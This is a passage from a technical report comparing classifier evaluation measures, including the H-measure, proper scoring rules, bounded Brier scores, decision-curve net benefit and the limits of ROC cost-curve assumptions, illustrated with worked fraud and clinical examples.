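with the first integral from 0 to p(−) and the second from p(−) to 1. H is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Hand labels the positive class 0, so his c puts its weight on missed positives, as it does here.

For the running example with balanced classes, L is 0.171 and L_max is 0.3125 on the normalised scale, so H = 0.45. H is 0.41 for B alone and 0.44 for the classifier at (0, 0.59), although B has the higher AUC.

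Tatti (2021), in *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time*, calculates H as a sum over the corners of the ROC convex hull. Each corner is the best choice for a range of c, and the integral over that range can be written with the incomplete beta function. The algorithm is meant for monitoring a classifier continuously, for example one that looks for abnormal events in computer logs, so it updates H as cases arrive and expire instead of recalculating it from scratch. Tatti notes that using the hull overstates the performance of the classifier as it stands.

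Unlike the AUC, H depends on the class mix. If 10% of cases are positive, the running example's H drops to 0.21, although no error rate changes. Hand thinks this dependence is necessary because loss depends on how many cases of each class there are. Flach and colleagues disagree because the same average, taken over skews, does not need the class mix. They describe H as the area under the cost curve, but with the cost proportion in place of the skew and a Beta(2,2) weight in place of a uniform one. They see no strong reason for either change.

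Hand's average suits users who know the class mix, and the average over skews suits those who don't, as with the two versions of the loss.

### The choice of weight

Hand wrote that he chose Beta(2,2) "arbitrarily". Flach and colleagues quote the word and add that the uniform weight is no more arbitrary and keeps the cost lines straight.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos reply that some arbitrariness is unavoidable, because problems differ and researchers hold different beliefs about costs. Coherence depends on each researcher using the same weight for every classifier on a given problem. They recommend reporting H twice, once with a weight that reflects the researcher's own view of the costs and once with a standard weight that makes studies comparable.

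Hand and Anagnostopoulos changed the H measure's default weight after hearing from users with very unbalanced data, including one dataset with 2.4% positive cases and another with 0.032%. A weight centred on equal costs makes little sense for such data, because at equal costs a classifier that flags no cases already has a very low expected cost. In card fraud, a false alarm may cost little more than a phone call, while a miss can cost thousands of dollars. The new default is Beta(π₁ + 1, π₀ + 1), where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of class 1 and class 0.

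This paper reverses the 2009 labels, so class 1 is now the positive class and c is the weight on false alarms. In this report's notation, the weight on missed positives follows Beta(p(−) + 1, p(+) + 1), which peaks at c = p(−). With 10% positives, the peak is at 0.9, where a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm and the two trivial classifiers have the same cost. This distribution gives the running example an H of 0.30, compared with 0.21 under Beta(2,2).

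Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that the new default reduces to Beta(2,2) for balanced classes, but their formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5). The difference is small, and H for the running example is 0.44 instead of 0.45.

A bigger problem is that the default makes beliefs about costs depend on class frequencies. If a disease's prevalence rises from 5% to 10%, the cost of a miss that the default treats as most likely falls from 19 false alarms to 9, although neither the disease nor its treatment has changed. Researchers who have any estimate of the costs can avoid this by using another formula from the same paper, which centres the weight on their estimate and has a separate parameter for how certain they are.

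### Proper scores as averages over costs

The H-measure assumes the best threshold at each cost c, so it does not measure calibration. If the predicted probabilities set the thresholds instead, as in a Brier curve, averaging the loss over the same cost weights gives a proper scoring rule, a much older kind of measure.

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. Flores and colleagues credit Schervish (1989), who built on work by Shuford and colleagues (1966), with showing that every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of cost-weighted errors. Each rule corresponds to a particular weight w(c).

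The case-by-case argument that gave the area under the Brier curve works for any weight. With a predicted probability of s, the penalties are

positive case: ∫ c·w(c) dc from 0 to 1 − s,
negative case: ∫ (1 − c)·w(c) dc from 1 − s to 1.

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −ln s for a positive case and −ln(1 − s) for a negative one, which is the log loss, or cross-entropy, used to train most classifiers. Hand's Beta(2,2) weight also gives a proper score. If isotonic regression first recalibrates the classifier's scores on the test cases, this proper score equals the L in the H-measure, up to a constant factor.

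The three weights differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. These are the penalties for a positive case:

| Predicted probability | Brier score | Log loss | Beta(2,2) score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.50 |

Lowering the predicted probability for a positive case from 0.10 to 0.01 doubles the log loss but hardly changes the other two. The log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so ratios between 10 and 100 get as much weight as ratios between 1 and 10. The total weight is infinite, and so is the penalty for predicting 0 for a positive case. This is a practical problem for isotonic regression, which can assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

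A Murphy diagram plots the cost-weighted error against the cost proportion, with thresholds set by the predicted probabilities. It is the same as a Brier curve up to a constant factor. According to Flores and colleagues, such plots go back to Thompson and Brier, Murphy developed them further, and Ehm and colleagues named them. Every proper score is an average of this curve with nonnegative weights, so a model whose curve is lower everywhere does better on all of them. Therefore, no proper score could rank R first among the three small models P, Q and R compared earlier. The curves of P and Q cross, so their order depends on the weights.

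### Scores for a limited range of costs

The Brier score gives weight to cost ratios that no user would consider, which is the core of a criticism by Assel and colleagues. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range. Suppose the user's threshold on the predicted probability, 1 − c, is somewhere between a and b, with all values equally likely. The bounded Brier score takes three steps:

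1. Clip every prediction to the range, so that anything below a becomes a and anything above b becomes b.
2. Calculate the Brier score of the clipped predictions.
3. Clip the true labels in the same way, subtract their Brier score, and divide by b − a.

Clipping works because two predictions on the same side of the range lead to the same decision at every threshold inside it.

The published theorem equates this score with the average regret, the expected cost when the two error costs add up to 1. The score is actually twice the average regret, as the proof in the appendix shows. The paper's statement about the ordinary Brier score omits the same factor of 2. For example, a constant prediction of 0.5 on balanced classes has a Brier score of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.125. The error doesn't change rankings, but anyone who converts the score into money without correcting for it will overstate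 the losses twofold.

In the fraud manager's case, a miss costs as much as five to twenty false alarms, so the threshold is between 1/21 and 1/6. With five legitimate accounts per fraudulent one, the corrected scores of the four groups are 0.67, 0.29, 0.09 and 0.02. Clipping them to the threshold range gives 0.167, 0.167, 0.091 and 0.048. The bounded Brier score is 0.091, compared with 0.120 for the uncorrected scores. Averaging the costs of B and C directly over the same range, with B used up to a cost ratio of ten and C above it, gives 0.045, half of 0.091.

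The bounded log loss works the same way but spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio. The choice of weight matters even within a narrow range. A uniform weight on c puts 64% of the weight on the part of the manager's range where B is cheaper. The logarithmic weight is split equally between B and C, because the ratio at which they cost the same, ten, is the geometric midpoint of five and twenty.

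By comparison, the standard H-measure uses a Beta(2,2) distribution, which puts only about 7% of its weight on this manager's range of cost ratios, five to twenty. Flores and colleagues also argue that experts can state a lower and an upper limit much more easily than the spread of a Beta distribution.

They tested the bounded scores on breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk threshold, but sources differ on whether that threshold is 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared two logistic models and two versions, one tuned to a 2% threshold, of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

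| | Brier score | Log loss | Bounded Brier score | Bounded log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without breast density | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with breast density | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost tuned to 2% | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The tuned model is clearly the worst over all thresholds but the best between 1.66% and 3%, where its bounded scores are about 18% to 20% lower. The table has no confidence intervals. The first three models have identical bounded scores to three figures, so the comparison in that range is effectively between the tuned model and a single alternative.

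These averages assume that the two error costs have the same sum at every threshold, which was not true in the example of lifestyle advice and statins. Flores and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When the class mix is uncertain

In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues propose a score for cases where the costs are fairly settled but the frequency of the positive class is not. The user fixes the cost ratio and gives the lowest and highest plausible frequencies. The method corrects the predictions for each frequency in that range by multiplying their odds, as in the fraud example, and averages the resulting cost. The average is uniform over the log odds of the frequency, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has about half its weight on each side of 1 in 1,000. As with the bounded log loss, clipping the scores gives the average without calculating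 the cost at each frequency.

Suppose a miss costs as much as ten false alarms and there are between four and eight legitimate accounts for each fraudulent one. With corrected scores, the manager should use B when there are more than five legitimate accounts per fraudulent one and C when there are fewer. The average cost over the range is 0.46 false alarms per case.

Flores and colleagues apply the idea to predictions of death in hospital from public intensive care records. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions for African American patients were badly miscalibrated, while those for Caucasian patients had almost no calibration loss. The AUC does not reflect this difference, whereas a score in units of cost measures ranking and calibration on one scale. Flores and colleagues treat the result as an illustration because African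 American patients made up only about a tenth of the data and about a tenth of all patients died.

### What a single number hides

A fixed classifier has two error rates, and Drummond and Holte point out that any single number loses part of that information. It can show that one classifier is better on average, but not under which conditions. They cite Adams and Hand's stronger claim that a summary over all cost ratios is "worthless" if the ratio is known to lie on one side of the point where two ROC curves cross.

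Classifiers A and C show how much can disappear. Suppose one team has only A, another has only C, and both can also use the trivial rules. With balanced classes, the two teams tie on every measure that treats the classes symmetrically:

| | AUC | Area under the envelope | H, Beta(2,2) | Cost at z = 1/6 | Cost at z = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.725 | 0.187 | 0.28 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| C | 0.725 | 0.187 | 0.28 | 0.167 | 0.125 |

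At each of the two skews, one team saves a quarter of the trivial cost and the other saves nothing.

Narrowing the range helps only if the curves don't cross inside it. The curves for B and C cross inside the manager's range, and two uniform averages over that range can differ on which one to keep. If the two error costs add up to 1 and all values of c are equally likely, B has the lower average cost, 0.048 against 0.052. If the cost of a false alarm is fixed at 1 and all cost ratios from five to twenty are equally likely, C has the lower average cost, 0.52 against 0.58.

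## Decision curves and net benefit

*Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, introduced a graph that medical researchers use to compare prediction models when the costs of errors vary. Vickers and Elkin wanted a method that accounted for clinical consequences but needed only the data used to test the model. A decision curve plots the net benefit of acting on a model's predictions against the threshold probability t, the risk of disease at which a patient would be equally content with or without treatment.

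### From a threshold to a net benefit

The threshold expresses the patient's view of the two errors. It equals 1 − c, the probability at which the user of a Brier curve starts to flag cases, so

C(false alarm) / C(miss) = t/(1 − t).

In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues give the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer. He considers an unnecessary biopsy a quarter as bad as a missed cancer, so he would accept four unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer.

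Net benefit gives each true positive a value of 1 and subtracts the false positives at this exchange rate:

net benefit = p(+)·TP − p(−)·FP·t/(1 − t).

A model that outputs probabilities flags everyone whose predicted risk is at least t, so its TP and FP change with t, while those of a yes-or-no test stay the same.

The same graph has two reference lines. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold. Treating everyone has a net benefit of p(+) − p(−)·t/(1 − t), which falls from p(+) at t = 0 to 0 at t = p(+). A model is worth using at thresholds where its curve is above both lines.

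Suppose 20% of patients have the disease and t is 0.1, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

| | True positives per 1,000 patients | False positives per 1,000 patients | Net benefit | Loss by cost proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 0.096 | 0.188 |
| B | 160 | 160 | 0.142 | 0.104 |
| C | 190 | 400 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| D | 116 | 80 | 0.107 | 0.167 |
| Treat everyone | 200 | 800 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
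| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.360 |

C is the best choice on both measures, and A and D do worse than treating everyone. C's net benefit is 0.0033 higher than B's, which is equivalent to 3.3 more true positives per 1,000 patients with no extra false positives, or 30 fewer false positives with no change in true positives.

Classifiers with similar net benefit can lead to very different numbers of treatments. At a threshold of 1/9, B and C both have a net benefit of 0.140, but using B means treating 320 of every 1,000 patients, while using C means treating 590. Millard and colleagues therefore advise also looking at the two error rates. A hospital short of staff would have good reason to choose B.

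The formula gives treating no one a net benefit of zero. Where treating everyone is the usual practice, one can instead count the unnecessary treatments a model avoids, p(−)·TN − p(+)·FN·(1 − t)/t. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, stress the distinction between net benefit for the treated and for the untreated. In the example, C scores 0.31 on the second version, equivalent to 31 avoided treatments per 100 patients, and B scores 0.28. The ranking is the same because the second version is the net benefit gained over treating everyone, multiplied by (1 − t)/t.

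*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) applies decision curves to a model for diagnosing a heart valve with two flaps instead of three. The model had a higher net benefit than treating no one at every threshold examined, but it beat treating everyone only from a threshold of about 0.23. A doctor who thinks a missed case is worse than about 3.3 false alarms would therefore do slightly better to treat every patient in the group studied as positive than to use the model.

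The paper links this result to the high proportion of patients with the condition. For example, B beats treating everyone at thresholds from 0.06 up if 20% of patients have the disease, but only from 0.20 up if half do. So a decision curve from a specialist clinic can make a model look less useful than it would be in a population where the disease is rarer.

Decision curves also appear in medical reporting guidelines. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item reporting checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, whether built with regression or machine learning. Papers should specify every measure and plot used to evaluate the model, such as those for discrimination (how well the model separates the classes), calibration and clinical utility. The glossary gives decision curve analysis as its example of a way to assess clinical utility. The checklist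 does not prescribe how to evaluate a model, so a paper without a decision curve can still comply.

### The conversion to cost curves

With t in place of 1 − c, the loss by cost proportion is 2{(1 − t)·p(+)·FN + t·p(−)·FP}. Dividing it by 2(1 − t) gives

p(+)·FN + p(−)·FP·t/(1 − t).

Subtracting this from p(+) leaves p(+)·TP − p(−)·FP·t/(1 − t), because p(+) − p(+)·FN = p(+)·TP. Therefore

net benefit = p(+) − loss/(2(1 − t)).

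For C at t = 0.1, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.098/1.8 = 0.146, as in the table. When the model's own probabilities set the threshold, the loss in the formula is the height of the model's Brier curve. Millard and colleagues prove the result in that form.

At any given threshold, p(+) and 2(1 − t) are the same for every model, so the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest loss. If the two graphs showed different best models at the same threshold, there would be an arithmetic error.

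In ROC space, a classifier's net benefit is p(+)·k, where k is the height at which its iso-performance line crosses the vertical axis. With 20% positives and t = 0.1, the line through C has slope 0.444 and crosses the axis at 0.728, so C's net benefit is 0.2 × 0.728 ≈ 0.146.

The graphs look different, though. Unless a fixed classifier has no false positives, its decision curve bends downwards instead of being a straight line, because t/(1 − t) grows faster and faster as t rises. The curve falls without limit near t = 1. The zero points also differ, since zero net benefit means doing as well as treating no one and zero loss means making no errors. Millard and colleagues think zero loss suits tasks where the alternative is close to perfect, such as people screening research articles by hand for a review.

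Some researchers divide net benefit by p(+) to express it as a share of the maximum. C achieves 73% of the maximum at t = 0.1. C scores only 39% on Richardson's scale for weather forecasts, which measures savings over the better trivial policy, because treating everyone already captures more than half of the possible benefit at this threshold.

### Averages over several thresholds

Vickers and Elkin's graph works best for comparing models at one threshold at a time. If one model has the highest curve over the whole relevant range, no averaging across thresholds is needed. But curves often cross, and one model may have to be used for patients with different thresholds.

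Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients, each with 20% positives. The threshold is 1/20 for one group and 1/3 for the other, and the hospital must choose A or C for everyone.

| | Net benefit, t = 1/20 | Net benefit, t = 1/3 | Average | Loss, t = 1/20 | Loss, t = 1/3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.177 |
| C | 0.169 | −0.010 | 0.079 | 0.059 | 0.280 | 0.170 |

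A has the higher average net benefit, but C has the lower average loss. The two measures rank the classifiers the same way within each group but differently for the hospital as a whole, because they weight the groups differently. Net benefit sets the cost of a miss at 1 in both groups. The loss sets the sum of the two error costs at 2, so a miss costs 1.9 in the first group and 1.33 in the second.

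Which average is right depends on why the thresholds differ. Millard and colleagues work through several cases, though without patient data. In one, people with osteoporosis can take either bisphosphonates or teriparatide to prevent fractures. Teriparatide is more effective and more expensive, and has a higher risk threshold. Averaging net benefit would be correct only if teriparatide's extra benefit exactly matched its extra price, so that the net loss from failing to treat someone who needed it was the same for both drugs.

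In their other example, doctors use a lower threshold for prostate biopsies in younger men. An older man has fewer years to gain from an early diagnosis and a greater risk of complications, so a miss costs less and a false alarm costs more. This is closer to the loss's assumption that the two costs have a constant sum. But that requires each extra year of age to lower one cost by as much as it raises the other, which may not hold, since Millard and colleagues cite evidence that cancers found by screening are more aggressive in older men.

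Flores and colleagues also use prostate cancer, but their patients agree on the value of survival and disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. Correctly treated patients suffer those side effects too, so a true positive is worth less to those who mind them more. Net benefit gives a true positive the same value for everybody, while the loss lets that value fall as the threshold rises, so they conclude that averaging the loss makes more sense here. Their argument holds for one treatment that is equally effective for everyone. It does not extend to the choice between lifestyle advice alone and lifestyle advice with statins, where the benefit changes.

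Net benefit can still be averaged across thresholds. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, propose a weighted area for cases where two decision curves cross in the range of interest. Flores and colleagues, in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, complain that decision curve analysis has avoided such areas and so offers no calculation when neither model is better throughout. Another way is to subtract net benefit from p(+) and multiply the result by 1 − t before averaging, which gives exactly half the average loss. Weighting thresholds by how common they are is not enough, however, because someone still has to decide how heavily to count a miss at one threshold compared with another.

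### What recalibration could gain

Bad calibration lowers a decision curve, just as it raises a Brier curve. Millard and colleagues suggest adding an upper envelope, the counterpart of the lower envelope of the cost lines. Its value at each t is the highest net benefit that any cutoff on the model's score achieves. The gap between this envelope and the model's curve shows how much net benefit recalibration could add.

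They illustrate this with 10,000 simulated cases, 20% of them positive. The scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.12, centred on 0.6 for positives and 0.4 for negatives. These distributions imply the following net benefits:

| Threshold t | Using the scores as probabilities | Upper envelope | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.112 | 0.149 | 0.111 |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.119 | 0 |
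| 0.4 | −0.076 | 0.078 | −0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.047 | −1.000 |

At a threshold of 0.4, treating patients by their scores is worse than treating no one. A score of 0.4 corresponds to a true risk of only about 6%, so many people who would not want treatment receive it. After recalibration, the same ranking would have a net benefit of nearly eight true positives per 100 patients. Millard and colleagues report that recalibration could substantially improve net benefit between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6.

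The simulation shows that the gap can be large, but its scores were constructed to be far from calibrated, so it does not show how often real models have such a gap. The envelope also has the same bias as any curve chosen on the test data. Millard and colleagues suggest computing confidence intervals for both curves before deciding whether to recalibrate.

### The dispute over the Brier score

The Brier score averages a model's performance over every threshold from 0 to 1. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that picking the model with the lowest score leads to bad clinical decisions. Their main example is cancer surgery, where the surgeon must decide whether to remove nearby lymph nodes in case the cancer has spread. Removing them is relatively harmless, but missing a spread leads to a recurrence, so low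 thresholds are appropriate.

They assume that the cancer has spread in 20% of patients and compare two tests that happen to have the same error rates as A and C. Flores and colleagues replied in 2025 by recalculating the comparison with a Brier score bounded to thresholds from 5% to 20%. The last column of the table gives their results.

| | Brier score | Net benefit, t = 5% | Net benefit, t = 20% | Bounded Brier score |
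|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test (A) | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| Sensitive test (C) | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

On the Brier score, A looks much better than C, and treating no one looks better than treating everyone. Both rankings are wrong for this surgeon, and net benefit at 5% reverses them. The Brier scores here are error rates, because each test result is used as a prediction of 0 or 1. When Assel and colleagues replaced each result with the actual risk of patients who get it, the scores moved closer together, but A's was still lower, at 0.117 compared with 0.139 for C.

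This happens because the Brier score averages over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. C has the higher net benefit below 20% and A has the higher net benefit above it, so A is better over four fifths of that range. Only 15% of the Brier score's weight lies between 5% and 20%.

Assel and colleagues found the same problem with miscalibrated models. They took a logistic model with an AUC of 0.75 and shifted its predictions up or down. The version that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it, 0.171 against 0.154. But overestimating is safer when a disease is dangerous to miss, and that version had the higher net benefit at a threshold of 5%, 0.158 against 0.148.

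Researchers have used Brier scores to evaluate tests and models meant for clinical use. Assel and colleagues cite a study of Zika tests in which a test with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity had a much worse Brier score than one with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In another study, researchers chose models by Brier score and then recommended them for setting drug doses before fertility treatment.

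With the bounded score, C beats A and treating everyone beats treating no one. The score ranks the eight rules that Flores and colleagues compare in the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold, except that treating everyone drops below the specific test, because treating everyone has no net benefit at a 20% threshold.

The reproduction by Flores and colleagues matches the original in the four rows above, but not in three of the rows for the logistic model. They report a Brier score of 0.17 for the well-calibrated version, compared with 0.139 in the original, and a better score of 0.15 for the version that underestimates risk. Shifting a calibrated model's predictions can only raise its expected Brier score, and with a million simulated cases the reversal can't be chance. Some of the settings or labels must therefore be wrong, so the table doesn't properly test the miscalibration example.

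The original figures can fill the gap. Converting net benefit into loss for the two miscalibrated models gives:

| | Loss, t = 5% | Loss, t = 10% | Loss, t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates risk | 0.079 | 0.151 | 0.252 |
| Underestimates risk | 0.098 | 0.183 | 0.254 |

The model that overestimates risk has the lower loss at all three thresholds, so a bounded score would very probably rank it higher, as Assel and colleagues think it should.

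Assel and colleagues showed that the ordinary Brier score is a poor way to choose a test for a particular clinical decision. They did not show that averaging over thresholds is a mistake, and they say they did not examine versions of the Brier score that weight the two errors differently. Their finding that net benefit always picked the right test is weaker evidence than it seems. They judged which test was right by the relative harm of the two errors, and they acknowledge that the threshold in net benefit encodes the same judgement. Flores and colleagues showed that restricting the range of thresholds removes the problem in the examples with fixed tests. For a surgeon with one threshold in mind, net benefit is simpler and gives the same answer as the loss. The bounded score is useful when the threshold is known only as a range and the curves cross inside it.

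Assel and colleagues also say that they have no general objection to the Brier score and use it in the early stages of building models. Hoessly (2026) takes a similar position in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. The score measures how close predictions are to the true risks, and Hoessly recommends reporting it with measures of calibration and of clinical utility, such as net benefit. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a true risk of 10%. A prediction of 0 has a better expected Brier score (0.100) than a prediction of 25% (0.1125), though many people would think the second prediction better. The conflict arises because the prediction of 0 leads to the wrong decision for anyone with a threshold below 10%, while the prediction of 25% does so for thresholds between 10% and 25%. Someone worried about a dangerous disease usually has a threshold below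 10%.

Vickers's group has since applied the same argument to the F score, a popular machine learning measure that combines precision with the share of positives caught. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, consider a cancer test where a miss can be fatal and a false alarm leads to a biopsy. F1, the usual version, which weights the two components equally, was highest for a more specific test, while net benefit was highest for the most sensitive one. F1 and net benefit can also rank A and C differently. With 20% positives, F1 is 0.59 for A and 0.48 for C, but C has the higher net benefit whenever a miss is worse than four false alarms.

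## When the assumptions behind the curves fail

Cost curves and the ROC convex hull rest on several assumptions, each of which fails in some applications. A cost line gives a classifier's cost at class mixes on which nobody has tested it. That cost is correct only if the classifier's false positive and true positive rates stay the same when the mix changes. The graphs also assume that all errors of one kind cost the same, that there are only two classes, that users decide each case separately, and that they want to minimize a weighted sum of the two error rates.

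### When the cases within a class change

Fawcett (2003) gave three examples of class frequencies that change while the classes themselves stay the same: a disease during an epidemic, fraud from month to month, and defective parts after a manufacturing change. Webb and Ting (2005), however, argued in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance Under Varying Class Distributions* that one can't expect ROC analysis to predict performance accurately if the class depends causally on some of the attributes, or if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates.

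Their example is a golfer who plays only on days that are pleasant and free of other commitments. Suppose half of all days are pleasant, half are free, and the two are unrelated. A classifier that knows only the weather predicts golf on every pleasant day. It never misses a golf day, so TP is 1, and its only errors are on pleasant days when the golfer is busy. Golf can become more common because the weather improves or because the golfer has more free time:

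| | Days with golf | FP | Predicted error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of days pleasant, half free | 25% | 0.33 | | 25% |
| 80% pleasant, half free | 40% | 0.67 | 20% | 40% |
| Half pleasant, 80% free | 40% | 0.17 | 20% | 10% |

The class prior rises to 40% in both cases. A cost line drawn from the original false positive and false negative rates predicts an error rate of 20%, but the true error rate is 40% in one case and 10% in the other.

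Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accept Webb and Ting's objection for problems like golf, where the attributes determine the class. They reply that in other problems the class determines the attributes. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing, so an epidemic increases the number of infected people but not the share of them who cough, unless the organism mutates. Similarly, in a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with heated vapour, more tubes get uneven coatings as the heating elements age, but a defective tube gives the same test readings as before.

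The direction of causation also matters when correcting scores for a new class mix. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old was right for the fraud scores. The golf classifier's score for a pleasant day is 0.5. If better weather doubles the prior odds of golf, the same correction raises the score to 0.67, but 0.5 remains correct because the golfer is still free on half of the pleasant days. If the extra golf instead comes from more free time, the true probability is 0.8 and both scores are wrong. Measures that average cost over a range of class mixes share this weakness because they rely on the same correction.

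Fawcett and Flach concede that FP and TP can change even when the class determines the attributes. Legitimate phone customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and fraudsters may also fall into groups. Suppose two thirds of defrauded accounts show heavy use and one third show light use, and B catches 95% of the first group and 50% of the second. B's TP is then 0.80, as before. If both groups double in size, TP stays at 0.80. If fraud doubles only because light-use fraud grows, TP falls to 0.65.

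Suppose there are 100 defrauded and 500 legitimate accounts, and a miss costs as much as five false alarms. If the number of defrauded accounts then doubles, the skew becomes 2/3. At that skew, B's original cost line gives a normalised cost of 0.20, but the true cost is 0.30, not much better than the 0.33 from flagging every account.

If the groups are known, a band can replace the single cost line. B's overall FN is a weighted average of its miss rates in the two groups, so it lies between 0.05 and 0.50 whatever the mix. At a skew of 2/3, this puts B's cost between 0.10 and 0.40. A manager who expects light-use cases to make up between a third and a half of all fraud can narrow that range to between 0.20 and 0.25. The band requires enough labelled cases from each group, and it can't account for kinds of fraud missing from the test data.

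Fawcett and Flach say critics of an assumption should ask how often it fails, what happens when it does, and what to use instead. They admit the first two questions may be hard to answer. Their evidence consists of examples, so the exchange doesn't settle how common each kind of problem is. They have a good case on the third question, because accuracy and precision depend on the same FP and TP, and also on the class mix. Drummond and Holte accept the restriction. When they say a graph covers "all" class distributions, they mean all priors with the mix of cases within each class unchanged. The practical check is to measure FP and TP again on recent labelled cases.

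### Errors of one kind with different costs

In the cloning data, a miss cost $0.40 for each stolen minute, so one missed account could cost far more than another. Critics had faulted ROC graphs for not handling costs that vary from case to case, and *ROC graphs with instance-varying costs* (Fawcett, 2006) presents a technique for adapting the graphs to do so.

One way to adapt the curves is to count money instead of cases. TP becomes the share of the total potential loss that the classifier catches, and FP becomes the share of the total potential cost of false alarms that it incurs. Suppose 20 of 100 defrauded accounts would lose $160 each and the other 80 would lose $10 each, for a total of $4,000. A false alarm on any of the 500 legitimate accounts costs $5. Classifier A catches 18 of the large cases and 32 of the small ones, while classifier B catches 10 large and 70 small.

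| | FP | TP by accounts | TP by money | Cost if every miss costs the average $40 | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 | $2,125 | $925 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.575 | $1,300 | $2,200 |

A costs less than half as much as B, although using the average loss makes B look much cheaper. In the graph measured in money, A has a lower FP and a higher TP than B, so it is better at every skew.

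The total loss from misses, divided by the number of cases, equals p(+) × (average loss per positive) × (share of the loss missed). This has the same form as the original expected cost, so the hull, the cost lines and the skew work as before, with average costs in place of fixed ones.

However, the rates now depend on how losses are spread across accounts. If every loss doubles, the points stay where they are, but a new tariff that affects only heavy users moves them. The estimates are also less certain, because most of the money is in a few accounts. In the example, the share of money caught, estimated from 100 positives, is about as uncertain as a rate estimated from 31 positives with equal losses.

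A single threshold on the predicted probability is also no longer the best rule. If a false alarm costs $5, an account that could lose $160 is worth checking when its probability of fraud is above 3%, while one that could lose $10 is worth checking only above 33%. Someone who can estimate the loss in advance should use it along with the probability, but the loss is often unknown when the decision has to be made.

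### More than two classes

With Q classes, a case from any class can receive Q − 1 wrong labels, so there are Q(Q − 1) kinds of error. Everson and Fieldsend (2005), in *Multi-class ROC analysis from a multi-objective optimisation perspective*, note that the unit of cost does not matter, so the costs have Q(Q − 1) − 1 free values. The priors add none, because each one only multiplies the costs of the errors on its own class.

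| Classes | Kinds of error | Values needed to describe an operating condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 19 |
| 10 | 90 | 89 |

With two classes, the costs and class priors combine into a single value, the skew, which fits on a horizontal axis. A full cost graph for three classes would need five such axes.

The convex hull still works in principle with more than two classes. According to Everson and Fieldsend, Srinivasan (1999) showed in *Note on the location of optimal classifiers in n-dimensional ROC space* that if each classifier for Q classes is a point whose coordinates are its Q(Q − 1) error rates, the optimal classifiers lie on the convex hull of the points. The two-class argument carries over because expected cost is still a weighted sum of the error rates.

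However, the hull is hard to visualize, and it may not shorten the list much. Everson and Fieldsend work with a larger set, the Pareto front. A classifier is on the front unless another classifier has a lower rate for at least one type of error and no higher rate for any other. In the running example, D is on the Pareto front but not on the hull. They tried 10,000 settings of a nearest-neighbour classifier on an artificial three-class problem, with 100 sets of costs for each, and got a front of about 7,500 combinations of settings and costs. A long list is to be expected with three classes. If the error rates of two classifiers were unrelated, one would beat the other on both error rates of a two-class problem half the time, but on all six error rates of a three-class problem only once in 32 times.

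A simpler approach is to draw one ROC graph per class, with that class as positive and all the others as negative. Fawcett's 2003 report describes these graphs and warns that they are sensitive to the class mix, because the negatives consist of several classes. The graphs also don't show which wrong label a case received. Suppose two classifiers sort patients into flu, cold and healthy, and each gets 90% of every class right. The first labels the other 10% of flu patients as having colds, of cold patients as healthy, and of healthy people as having flu. The second makes the opposite mistakes, so it labels 10% of flu patients as healthy.

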